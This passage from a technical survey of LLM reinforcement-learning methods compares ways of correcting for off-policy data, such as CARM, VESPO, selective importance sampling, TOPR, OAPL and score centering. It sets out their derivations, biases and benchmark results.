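where δ is a fixed threshold. The rule thus removes poor responses that the model has already become much less likely to write. GSPO's lower limit removes the same kind of response, but DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps GRPO's token ratios for the responses that remain.

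### Trust Region Masking

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a single large change, such as a switch to a different expert. *Trust Region Masking* drops the whole response if the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions exceeds δ after any of its prefixes:

keep the response only if maxₜ KL(hₜ) ≤ δ

Computing this exactly requires the full next-token distributions. If storing them takes too much memory, Li, Liu and colleagues suggest using half the squared log-ratio of each generated token instead. They divide the gradient by the number of responses before rejection, so a batch with many rejections produces a smaller gradient.

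The mask comes with a guarantee of improvement, based on the bounds on the surrogate's error described earlier. The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below δ after every prefix the model could reach, including those that no response in the batch contains. The mask therefore removes responses only when this condition has failed and the bound no longer applies.

Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and use the mask for two more modest purposes, to remove responses whose token ratios would make the gradient very noisy and to test the condition by the share of responses accepted. They recommend keeping that share above 70%. They also derive a guarantee that does not need the condition, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses from the guaranteed improvement.

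In their experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, training was stable with either δ = 0.05 or a limit of 0.001 on a response's average divergence. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed alone but worked when combined. The guarantee can't explain these results, because at δ = 0.05 the Pinsker-Marginal bound for 4,096 tokens is about 2,600, while the largest possible reward is 1.

The mask also rejects long responses more often because they have more tokens that could exceed the limit. If one token in 10,000 exceeded it at random, the mask would reject about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses. The paper proposes variants that adjust for length.

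### Deviations that cancel within a response

Suppose one token's ratio is 10 and the next one's is 0.1. Their geometric mean is 1, so a mask based on s accepts the pair even though both probabilities changed tenfold. CARM, the method of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, prevents this by taking absolute values before averaging:

keep the response only if exp( (1/T) Σₜ |log ρₜ| ) ≤ τ

With τ = 1.02, at most 8.9% of the tokens in an accepted response can have ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.28. The bound covers only generated tokens and doesn't limit the KL divergence of the full distributions.

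Such cancellation is correct in the exact weight, since 10 × 0.1 is 1. CARM measures how much the policy has changed along a response, not the response's importance weight, and the two can differ greatly. One real response of 8,619 tokens had a geometric mean within 0.25% of 1, so a mask with a limit of 1.005 accepted it. Its CARM score was 1.025, just above the limit of 1.02. Over 8,619 tokens, a geometric mean 0.25% away from 1 corresponds to an exact weight of about 2 billion or its reciprocal.

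Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared four masks added to GRPO, using three random seeds. The mathematics scores are averages over three years of AIME and a harder set called BeyondAIME, and the code scores are averages over four programming benchmarks.

| Mask | Mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B | Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | Code, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| IcePop | 36.9% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
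| Trust Region Masking | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Geometric mean | 61.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| CARM | 63.5% | 70.4% | 68.3% |

On the smaller model, most of the gain came from masking by geometric mean, and preventing cancellation added 1.9 points. On the larger model, the two steps contributed about equally in mathematics. Both masks excluded more than half of all responses from the updates during mathematics training. Trust Region Masking excluded even more responses and scored lower.

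They also tested DeepSeek's idea of masking only responses with negative advantages. With CARM's score and threshold, this lowered the AIME average from 75.6% to 60.3%. The test did not use DeepSeek's score or threshold, so it doesn't show that the rule in DeepSeek-V3.2 was a poor choice. The comparison also left out a mask in verl that averages ρ − 1 − log ρ, which prevents cancellation too because it is never negative.

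### VESPO's smooth weight

Shen and colleagues replace w with a smooth function φ(w). Averaging with weights φ(w) under μ is the same, up to a constant factor, as averaging over responses from the distribution

Q(y) = μ(y) φ(w) / Z, where Z = E_μ[φ(w)]

If φ(w) = w, then Q is π, and if φ(w) = 1, it is μ. They therefore choose Q first and work back to φ. Their method, VESPO, begins with the problem of minimising

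KL(Q ‖ μ) − α E_Q[log w], subject to E_Q[w] ≤ C

The first term keeps Q close to the policy that generated the data. The second favours responses that π makes more likely, and α sets its strength. The constraint limits the variance because, when Q = π, E_Q[w] equals E_μ[w²], the second moment of the exact weight.

Adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives

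log Q − log μ − α log w + λw + constant = 0

Solving for Q gives

Q ∝ μ × w^α × e^(−λw)

The factor after μ is the new weight. Writing c₁ for α and c₂ for λ, and rescaling so that on-policy responses have a weight of 1, gives

φ(w) = w^c₁ exp(c₂(1 − w))

The derivation justifies the shape of this function, but Shen and colleagues chose its constants based on performance in experiments. They use c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3 for positive advantages, and c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 2 for negative ones. Without the variance constraint, α = 1 would give π, so both settings favour high-weight responses more strongly than importance sampling does, until the exponential factor suppresses them.

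| Exact weight w | φ(w), positive advantage | φ(w), negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0066 | 0.00086 | 0.0000021 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0060 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 0.00000005 | 0.0004 |

The first row shows the typical weight of a 1,000-token response in the running example. VESPO reduces it by a further factor of 8 if the advantage is positive and about 3,000 if it is negative. With 10,000 tokens and the same χ², a typical weight would be about 10⁻²², and nearly every response would contribute almost nothing to the update. VESPO can therefore learn from long responses only if the policies stay much closer together than in this example.

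The variance bound is

E_μ[φ(w)²] ≤ Z × K × C

where K is the largest value of φ(w)/w. K is finite only if c₁ ≥ 1, because otherwise φ(w)/w grows without limit as w approaches 0. For c₁ above 1,

K = ((c₁ − 1)/c₂)^(c₁ − 1) × exp(c₂ − c₁ + 1)

which is about 2.46 for positive advantages and 1 for negative ones. However, Shen and colleagues also prove that φ never exceeds 1.21 or 1.24 at these settings. This alone keeps the second moment below about 1.54, for any data, and φ has a finite maximum whenever c₁ and c₂ are positive. The condition c₁ ≥ 1 is therefore necessary for their bound but not for limited variance.

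### How VESPO performed on stale data

Shen and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems for 1,500 updates, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Each update used a mini-batch of 256, and in the main comparison each batch was eight times the size of a mini-batch. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. SAPO replaces the clipping of token ratios with a smooth function.

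| Model | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 26.7% | 24.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.6% | 56.4% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |

VESPO's large gain appeared only on the mixture-of-experts model, where it scored 70.0% against 59.1% for the best competing method. A separate comparison on that model included BAPO, which adjusts PPO's clipping limits during training. BAPO scored 63.6%, reducing VESPO's lead from 10.9 to 6.4 points.

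They then varied the batch size from 4 to 64 times the mini-batch size for the same model. In the largest batches, the last responses had a policy lag of 63.

| Batch size ÷ mini-batch size | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 20.9% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 61.8% |

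VESPO's accuracy also fell with staleness, but at a staleness of 64 it was still higher than GRPO's or GSPO's at any batch size. The same constants worked for code generation, where VESPO averaged 63.0% and the best competing method 61.8%. Shen and colleagues selected each method's best checkpoint by its average benchmark score. They used the published settings for the competing methods, and tuning those methods for this model might narrow the gap.

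Using c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3 for both signs of the advantage made training unstable. This setting limits every weight to about 1.2, so a few enormous weights can't be the cause. Stability seems to depend more on how strongly the method reduces the weight of poor responses that have become less likely.

The other test applied φ to the geometric mean s instead of w, and training collapsed after about 350 steps. Shen and colleagues attribute the collapse to length normalisation, which they say lets long responses dominate the gradient. But φ(s) is almost exactly 1 for nearly every response, and this variant had no clipping, so it trained with almost no correction. The collapse is therefore better evidence against training that way than against GSPO, which clips responses and divides each gradient by the response's length.

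Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, object that VESPO gives almost no weight to correct responses that the model has become unlikely to write, although these may be the ones it most needs to relearn. For positive advantages, they replace w with

φ₀(w) = [ (1 − β) + β w^(a − 1) ]^(1/(a − 1)), with a > 1

and multiply it by exp(λ(1 − φ₀)) to suppress large weights. With a = 2 and β = 0.5, φ₀ is (1 + w)/2, so a correct response keeps at least half its on-policy weight even when w is close to zero. For negative advantages, the weight still falls to zero at both extremes.

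ReSPO reached a higher reward than VESPO late in training in five of six settings, on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 30 billion parameters. A response that π would almost never generate should have a weight near zero in an estimate of π's gradient, and ReSPO deliberately gives up part of this importance correction.

### Bias, variance and length compared

In the 1,000-token example, VESPO's weights for positive advantages would give 1,000 rollouts an effective sample size of about 150, compared with about 60 for a cap or mask at 8. GSPO without clipping would give almost 1,000, but only because it hardly corrects for the change of policy. A high effective sample size alone is not a reason to prefer a method.

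| Method | Source of bias | Variance | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | None | Grows exponentially if the policies keep differing | Long responses have the most extreme weights |
| GSPO | Weights stay near 1, and clipping drops some responses | Very low | The correction shrinks with length, and short responses are outside the limits more often |
| FSPO | Clipping drops some responses | Depends on limits that widen with length | A similar share is outside the limits at every length |
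| Cap or mask on w | Responses that π favours most count too little or not at all | Limited by C | Long responses reach the limit more often |
| Trust Region Masking | One large divergence removes a response | That of the remaining token ratios | Long responses have more chances of rejection |
| CARM | A large average change removes a response | That of the remaining token ratios | The threshold applies to an average per token |
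| VESPO | Weights far from 1 shrink towards zero | No weight exceeds 1.24 | Long responses can lose almost all their weight |

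## Can the ratio be dropped for some tokens, or for all?

Another option is to drop the ratio, since a fixed weight of 1 has no variance. Dropping it for every token, however, also removes the off-policy correction. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li et al.) proposes selective importance sampling (SIS), which drops the ratio only for tokens that pass a random test. Other methods drop it for every token, or only for good responses.

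### Rejection sampling

The test comes from rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. Suppose μ generates a token v with ratio ρ = π(v)/μ(v), and let M be the largest ratio of any token after the same prefix. The test accepts v with probability ρ/M. The chance that μ generates v and the test accepts it is

μ(v) × π(v)/(μ(v) × M) = π(v)/M

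The probability of drawing token v from μ and accepting it is proportional to π(v) for every token, so the accepted tokens follow π exactly. In the two-token example, where the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, the upper bound M is 1.1. The test accepts every A and 82% of Bs. Out of 1,000 tokens from μ, about 500 As and 409 Bs remain, so 55% are As, as under π.

SIS gives accepted tokens a weight of 1 and keeps rejected tokens with their usual ratio ρ, whereas ordinary rejection sampling discards them. These weights replace the token ratios in GRPO, DAPO or GSPO.

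Finding M exactly requires comparing both policies across the whole vocabulary. SIS therefore compares them only on the K tokens most likely under μ, and tokens outside this set always keep their ratio. Accepted tokens then follow π restricted to the K tokens. This distribution differs from π in total variation by the probability that π gives to all other tokens, which is usually small. The test added about 5 seconds to training steps of about 8 minutes.

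The shortcut matters most for extreme ratios. In an earlier example, a rare token's probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100. If that were the largest ratio, the exact test would accept only 1% of tokens after that prefix, but it would always accept the rare token and reduce its weight to 1. Under the shortcut with K = 10, the rare token is usually outside the set, so it keeps its weight of 100 unless clipping removes it.

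### Is the result unbiased?

Li and colleagues write that a weight of 1 for accepted tokens "introduces zero bias". That is true of an average over the accepted tokens alone. But the update also includes the rejected tokens, and the two groups together do not give the right average. A token with ratio ρ has an average weight of

(ρ/M) × 1 + (1 − ρ/M) × ρ = ρ + ρ(1 − ρ)/M

The correct value is ρ, so the last term is a bias.

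| Token | Correct weight | Chance of acceptance | Average weight under SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 100% | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 82% | 0.98 |

If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the SIS estimate of the expected reward is 0.5, the same as with no correction, while the true value is 0.55. Dividing by the average weight raises the estimate only to 0.505.

Only tokens that the test rejects keep their correction, so for ratios near 1, the share of the correction that remains is close to the overall rejection rate. In the mathematics runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the test accepted 80–95% of tokens, so roughly 5–20% of the correction remained. Giving accepted tokens a weight of M and rejected tokens a weight of 0 would remove the bias, but in the example the variance of the weights would be 0.1, ten times that of the plain ratios.

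The paper also claims that SIS brings the token-level gradient closer to the exact gradient, because it lowers D, the sum of the absolute log-ratios, in the bound described earlier. But the proof in the appendix replaces the original ratios with the SIS weights throughout the bound. The bound then compares the SIS gradient with a sequence-level gradient weighted by the product of the SIS weights, not with the exact gradient.

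The all-"a" response of 20 tokens is a counterexample to the stronger claim. If "a" has the largest ratio, 1.1, the test accepts all 20 tokens, so D and the claimed limit on the error are both zero. But the exact weight is 6.73 and SIS uses 1, so the difference is 5.73, slightly more than the 5.63 for plain token ratios. By the same reasoning, setting every ratio to 1 would always make the limit zero, however far apart the policies were.

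### What SIS gained in training

Li and colleagues added SIS to three methods and kept all other training settings the same. The mathematics runs made 1,600 updates on responses of up to 3,072 tokens. The search runs, in which the model used a search engine to answer questions, made 800 updates. Each score is an average over four mathematics benchmarks or six question-answering benchmarks.

| Model and task | GRPO | + SIS | DAPO | + SIS | GSPO | + SIS |
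|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 49.1% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 55.1% | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | 51.3% | 57.7% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 53.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 26.8% | 29.8% | 31.0% | 35.5% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, search | 45.8% | 47.8% | 44.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, search | 48.0% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 49.9% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

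All 15 averages rose, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The size of each gain is less certain because the paper reports no repeated training runs. It averages scores over 32 answers per problem on the small competitions, which reduces noise in the evaluation but not variation between training runs.

The choice of K also favours SIS. The text gives K = 10 for the whole paper, but the list of settings gives 10 for GRPO, 30 for DAPO and 50 for GSPO on the dense models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each method's highest reported mathematics score with SIS came at the K listed for it. At K = 10, GSPO with SIS scored 52.3%, slightly below GSPO alone.

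A wider comparison on the same model covers other ways of weighting tokens.

| Weight on each token | Average over four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1 for every token | 47.3% |
| Token ratio without clipping | 48.1% |
| GRPO | 49.1% |
| DPPO | 49.5% |
| DAPO | 51.2% |
| SIS without clipping | 51.8% |
| GSPO | 52.4% |
| SIS with GRPO | 52.6% |
| CISPO | 54.4% |
| SIS with DAPO | 55.1% |

CISPO, which only caps large ratios, scored within a point of the best combination. At K = 10, SIS with DAPO scored 54.2%, slightly less than CISPO.

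SIS helped about as much when the data were older. With four updates per batch, it added 3.5 points to GRPO, 3.9 to DAPO and 1.1 to GSPO. With 16 updates, where the policy lag reaches 15, it added 3.3, 4.1 and 1.2. A better correction for off-policy data should help more as the data age, so the gains may come from something else.

### Why a biased weight could still help

Accepting some bias can reduce the total error when there are few samples. In the two-token example, estimating the expected reward from n tokens gives an expected squared error of 0.3025/n with exact ratios and 0.25/n + 0.0025 with SIS, so SIS has the smaller error for n up to 20. GRPO's token ratios are only a partial correction, so moving them towards 1 does not always make the gradient worse.

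But low variance can't be the whole explanation, because giving every token a weight of 1 has the least variance and scored lowest. SIS without clipping gives each token either a weight of 1 or its plain ratio, and it scored more than three points higher than using either one for every token. This may be because the choice depends on the ratio. With M = 1.1, a token whose ratio has fallen to 0.1 is rarely accepted and has an average weight of 0.18, while a token with a ratio of 1.1 always gets a weight of 1. Within the top K, SIS therefore works like a soft cap, reducing high ratios and keeping very low ones low. CISPO's high score fits this explanation.

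SIS also loosens clipping. A token with a ratio of 1.3 and a positive advantage contributes nothing in GRPO, but if SIS accepts it, its weight becomes 1 and clipping no longer applies. Qi and colleagues found that removing the clipping limits for rare tokens made learning faster, so looser clipping may account for part of the gain when SIS is combined with GRPO or DAPO.

### Keeping the clipping but not the weight

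In GRPO, the ratio multiplies each token's gradient and determines which tokens clipping removes. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the weight and clipping separately while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown arithmetic puzzles. Training stayed stable without the weight, though the final results were slightly worse, but it became unstable without clipping. Removing the weight also didn't make DAPO, GSPO or Dr. GRPO (a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation) less stable. Dr. GRPO was stable even without clipping, perhaps because its updates are smaller.

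The importance weight had little to correct in these runs. The GRPO test made two updates per batch, so the policy lag never exceeded 1. The training software also recomputed the old probabilities, so the ratios did not include training–inference mismatch. That mismatch was large in the runs by Zheng, Lin and colleagues that collapsed without token ratios.

With one update per batch, the recomputed ratio is always 1 and clipping never acts. GRPO eventually collapsed in this setting, and a small KL penalty towards the starting model didn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced clipping with a rule that needs only the current model's probabilities. Their method, likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), gives every token a weight of 1 but drops a response if

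(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | hₜ) > −0.15

This rule removes responses whose tokens have a typical probability above 0.86. The argument for it is that changing a token's probability from p to p + δ requires a KL divergence of at least about δ²/(2p(1 − p)), which for the same δ is 25 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. However, an update changes the probabilities only through the model's weights. For the same change in the adjustable weight z, a near-certain token adds far less divergence than an uncertain one, as an earlier example showed. The researchers reply that the optimiser enlarges small gradients, but it rescales the gradient for each model weight, not for each token.

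The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so smaller batches don't explain the stability. Dropping only the high-probability responses with positive advantages also led to collapse. On Countdown, LGPO removed about a quarter of all tokens. Of these, 49% had zero advantage, 45% negative and 6% positive. Its main effect on the gradient is therefore to stop updates from lowering the probability of responses that the model is confident in.

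With the 3-billion-parameter model, LGPO averaged 26.0% on four mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 25.5%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were 34.0% and 33.0%. An epoch took 2.85 hours with LGPO instead of 3.37 because the training software no longer computed old probabilities. A system that records probabilities during generation can skip that computation without LGPO.

LGPO also worked with more updates per batch. With 16 updates on Countdown, its final reward was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO and 0.70 for a combination of the two. But a looser threshold led to early collapse, and a tighter one slowed learning before training became unstable.

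### Why old bad responses can cause a runaway

Training with neither a ratio nor any other limit often fails. In the same Countdown setup, a loss modelled on GPG, an earlier method of this kind, collapsed within 120 to 180 steps in both runs. *ASymPO* (2026) reports similar failures in asynchronous training, where the reward under GPG and under a plain policy-gradient loss reached a high level early and then fell almost to zero. SPO and AsymPO, which scale negative advantages separately, stayed stable without any probabilities from μ.

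Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why bad responses are the problem. If good responses earn +1 and bad ones −1, training on data from μ without a ratio maximises

Σ_good μ(y) log π(y) − Σ_bad μ(y) log π(y)

The first sum can't exceed zero, because no probability is above 1. The second part has no upper limit, because −log π(y) grows without bound as π(y) approaches zero for any bad response in the data. The objective can therefore always be increased by lowering π(y) further.

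In the two-token example, let A earn +1 and B earn −1, and let μ give each a probability of 0.5. The table shows how strongly one sample pushes up z, the number that controls π(A).

| π(B) | One good A, no ratio | One bad B, no ratio | One bad B, with its ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

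The gradient from good samples shrinks as the model learns, while the gradient from bad samples grows. On-policy training avoids this problem because the model rarely generates B once its probability is low. In old data, B still makes up half the samples, and the ratio corrects for this by shrinking the weight of each B as π(B) falls. In a language model, the parameters that control one token also affect predictions after many other prefixes, so continuing to lower the probability of old mistakes can damage unrelated text.

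PPO's lower clipping limit provides some protection against this. *BAPO* (2025) found that loosening the lower limit reduced performance and sped up entropy collapse, while raising the upper limit improved performance.

### Different rules for good and bad responses

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method of Le Roux and colleagues, drops the ratio only where it is safe to do so.

| Response | Weight |
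|---|---|
| Good | 1 |
| Bad | min(w, 1) |

Here w is the weight for the whole sequence. A good response gets full weight even if π has become unlikely to write it, so the model can relearn it quickly. A bad response counts less as the model becomes less likely to produce it. The researchers prove that the objective has an upper limit with these weights, and that setting any minimum weight above zero for bad responses would remove that limit.

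No weight exceeds 1, so the sequence weight can't make the variance explode. But long bad responses soon hardly count. In the running example with 1,000 tokens and χ² = 0.01, the typical weight is 0.0066 and the average of min(w, 1) is about 0.11. TOPR would then learn almost entirely by imitating good responses.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on much shorter text. They used Llama 3 8B to generate 16 responses of up to 512 tokens for each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems, then trained the model on them once without generating any more. Training without a ratio improved the model at first, but eventually most of its outputs contained no readable answer. PPO soon stopped improving because most responses moved outside its limits on the ratio. TOPR kept improving and reached the highest accuracy. Training on good responses alone was stable but ended with clearly lower accuracy, so including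 the bad responses helped.

Uncapped sequence weights did as well as TOPR under the default settings. Their gradients grew steadily, but gradient clipping limited the size of each step. When the researchers loosened the clipping a hundredfold and raised the share of bad responses to 60%, uncapped weights left the model worse than it was before training, while TOPR still improved it. High variance was therefore harmful only when nothing else limited the size of the steps.

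Lowering the baseline also weakens the push from bad responses. Le Roux and colleagues prove that, without a ratio, subtracting a baseline c from every reward adds −c × KL(μ‖π) to the loss, so a negative c pulls π back towards μ. Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) lowers GRPO's group-mean baseline for the same purpose. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* describes this change as adding a term that trains the model to imitate an older version of itself. To be completely safe, the baseline must be as low as the worst reward, but bad responses then have no negative influence.

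Lei and colleagues compared AsymRE with GRPO on stale rollouts. AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4%. But AsymRE scored lower on all three competition sets, with 14.2% against GRPO's 18.5% on AIME 2025, so its higher average came from the other four benchmarks.

### Replacing the weight with a KL penalty

Whether the ratio can be dropped in principle depends on the form of the best policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) examines when updates that multiply each response's score by a weight and an advantage would leave the best policy unchanged once it had been found. Without a KL penalty, the weight must equal the full sequence ratio, up to a constant factor, for every response whose reward differs from the baseline. With a KL penalty, the ratio can instead be dropped entirely if a particular baseline is used.

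The alternative works because of a property of the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose training maximises E_π[R] − β KL(π‖μ). The best policy is

π*(y) = μ(y) × e^((R(y) − V)/β), where V = β log E_μ[e^(R/β)]

V is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

R(y) − β log(π*(y)/μ(y)) = V

The left side is the reward minus the penalty for that response, and it has the same value for every response. With V as the baseline, every advantage is zero at the best policy, so no sample can move the model away from it, whichever policy generated the sample. Until the model reaches the best policy, though, the update can differ from the true gradient.

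Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, turn this equation into a training method called OAPL. For each response, it minimises

( β log w − (R − V) )²

with V estimated from the group of responses to the same prompt. The resulting update is proportional to

(R − V − β log w) ∇log π(y | x)

This is REINFORCE without an importance weight, but the advantage still contains the logarithm of the sequence weight, log w. As a bad response becomes less likely, log w becomes more negative and gradually cancels the pressure to lower its probability further, which prevents a runaway decrease. The logarithm also avoids variance that grows exponentially with response length. In the running example at 1,000 tokens, log w has a standard deviation of about 3.2, while w has a second moment of 21,000. Moonshot's Kimi models use a related loss, which *Group-Relative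 REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* describes as REINFORCE with a squared penalty.

The experiments depart from the theory by using β = 1 to estimate V but β = 0.001 in front of log w. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, V is 0.62, and the loss is zero only when log w is 380 for correct responses and −620 for wrong ones. No policy can meet these targets for every response, because the probabilities would sum to far more than 1. The penalty is also weak, since at log w = −10 it cancels only 0.01 of the 0.62 push to make a wrong response less likely. The results therefore support the method as tested, but not the proof's explanation of why it works.

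In the mathematics test, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. With OAPL, they sent new weights to the inference software only every 50 steps, while GRPO's data were at most one step old. Over three runs per method, OAPL still reached higher accuracy than GRPO on three competition sets. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. An OAPL run that sent weights every 100 steps was also stable. The researchers searched four combinations of OAPL's constants and report no similar search for GRPO. The comparison changes both the loss and how often the inference software gets new weights, so it can't separate their effects.

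In the coding test, the researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model and made about 400 updates on one fixed set of responses, then generated a second set and trained on it for four passes. On 279 programming problems, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. The new model was trained on about 200,000 responses, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder. This was a single run, and the researchers chose the best of four checkpoints.

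### How old the data were

The tests cover very different amounts of policy lag.

| Method | Largest lag tested, in updates | Model in that test | Needs probabilities from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 15 | Qwen3-8B-Base | Yes |
| LGPO | 15 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | No |
| OAPL, mathematics | About 100 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Yes |
| OAPL, code | About 400 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes |
| TOPR | Perhaps 15,000 | Llama 3 8B | For bad responses only |

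The figure for TOPR is an estimate that assumes each update used eight of about 120,000 responses, one for each processor on a standard machine. The lag is hard to compare with the others because the batches are so small and the responses so short.

The methods tested on the oldest data still use μ's probabilities, either in a logarithm or for bad responses. LGPO doesn't use them, but Zhang and colleagues expect it to get worse at a large enough lag and recommend methods with a KL penalty, such as OAPL, at such lags.

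## Is variance what makes runs collapse, or is it a persistent bias?

Many of the remedies so far limit large weights, because a few of them can make the gradient very noisy. In support of this view, Huang and colleagues found that the effective sample size fell before their runs collapsed. But training can also collapse when every token has a weight of 1, so the weights have no variance. Researchers have proposed that collapse could also come from a small bias that pushes every update the same way, or from stale gradients, which tend to repeat the previous step until the model overshoots.

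### Drift

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to a bias they call drift. It arises because the inference software samples a token from μ, while the training software computes the token's score, s = ∇log π(y | h), from π. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the average update after a given prefix is

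E_μ[R s] = E_μ[R] × s̄ + Cov_μ(R, s), where s̄ = Σ_v μ(v) ∇log π(v)

The covariance is the learning signal, because it depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term, drift, depends on the rewards only through their average. When π equals μ, s̄ is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Otherwise, s̄ is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on μ's output would move the model, so a positive average reward pulls π towards μ.

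In the two-token example, let π(A) be 0.55 and μ(A) be 0.5. The score is 0.45 for A and −0.55 for B, so s̄ is −0.05. If both tokens earn a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, but the average update still lowers z. With a fixed μ, z would fall only until π matched μ. But in reinforcement learning, the inference software receives the new weights after each update. If its numerical error always makes its z 0.2 lower than the trainer's, the gap never closes. At a learning rate of 1, 100 average updates would lower π(A) from 0.55 to about 0.07.

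Subtracting GRPO's group mean would prevent this, because it makes every advantage zero when all rewards are equal. But it doesn't remove drift after individual prefixes. After a prefix that usually leads to a correct answer, the average advantage is positive, so drift pulls π towards μ. After a prefix that contains a mistake, the average advantage is negative, so drift pushes π away from μ.

Drift would explain why supervised fine-tuning is stable on text from a different model, while reinforcement learning can collapse because of rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation by training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with slightly altered weights in the inference software. When the inference software never received new weights, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When it received them after every step, those rewards were the least stable and group-centred rewards the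 most stable. This fits the theory, because drift is proportional to the average reward. But rewards without a baseline also give noisier gradients, so the comparison doesn't rule out variance as the cause.

### The additive correction

Score centering subtracts s̄ from the score of each token. Since the average of s − s̄ under μ is zero, only the signal remains:

E_μ[R (s − s̄)] = Cov_μ(R, s)

In the example, the centred scores are 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 for A and −0.55 + 0.05 = −0.5 for B, the same scores that μ would give. The same happens in a full model at the logits, the numbers that the last layer turns into token probabilities. The score with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus π's probabilities. Centring replaces π's probabilities with μ's.

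| Weighting | Average update if only A earns 1 | Average update if A and B both earn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient at π | 0.2475 | 0 |
| No correction | 0.225 | −0.05 |
| Exact token ratio | 0.2475 | 0 |
| Score centering | 0.25 | 0 |

Exact token ratios also remove drift, but a rare token can have a very large ratio, and capping it brings some of the drift back. In the example, a cap of 1.05 would leave an average update of −0.011 when both tokens earn a reward of 1. Score centering needs no ratio, and its correction is the same whichever token the software samples. It has a different error because it computes the covariance under μ instead of π. That error is small here (0.25 instead of 0.2475) but can grow as the policies diverge.

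Han and Hu show that score centering adds nothing when the weights apply to whole responses and the group mean is the baseline. But with capped token ratios, using the group mean without score centering generally biases the estimate.

Computing s̄ exactly requires μ's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore record only the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest with the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. This added less than 1% to the running time, and recording 32 tokens worked as well.

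### Tests of score centering

The methods in the main comparison all used the same policy gradient with one update per batch, and differed only in how they corrected for the mismatch. The smaller model was Qwen3-0.6B, trained on Countdown with responses of up to 512 tokens. In one test, Marek and Ryabinin added a random offset to the weights in the inference software and kept it fixed throughout the run. Larger offsets led to earlier collapse. DPPO collapsed at about steps 160, 80 and 20, from the smallest of the three offsets to the largest. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) with a cap of 2 was stable at the smallest offset and collapsed at about steps 180 and 40 at the other two. Only score centering, alone or combined with capped or masked ratios, kept training stable at the largest offset.

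The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, trained on mathematics problems with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Here the mismatch came from reducing the precision of the inference software. The values are accuracies on the training problems.

| Precision during inference | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | Similar | Similar |
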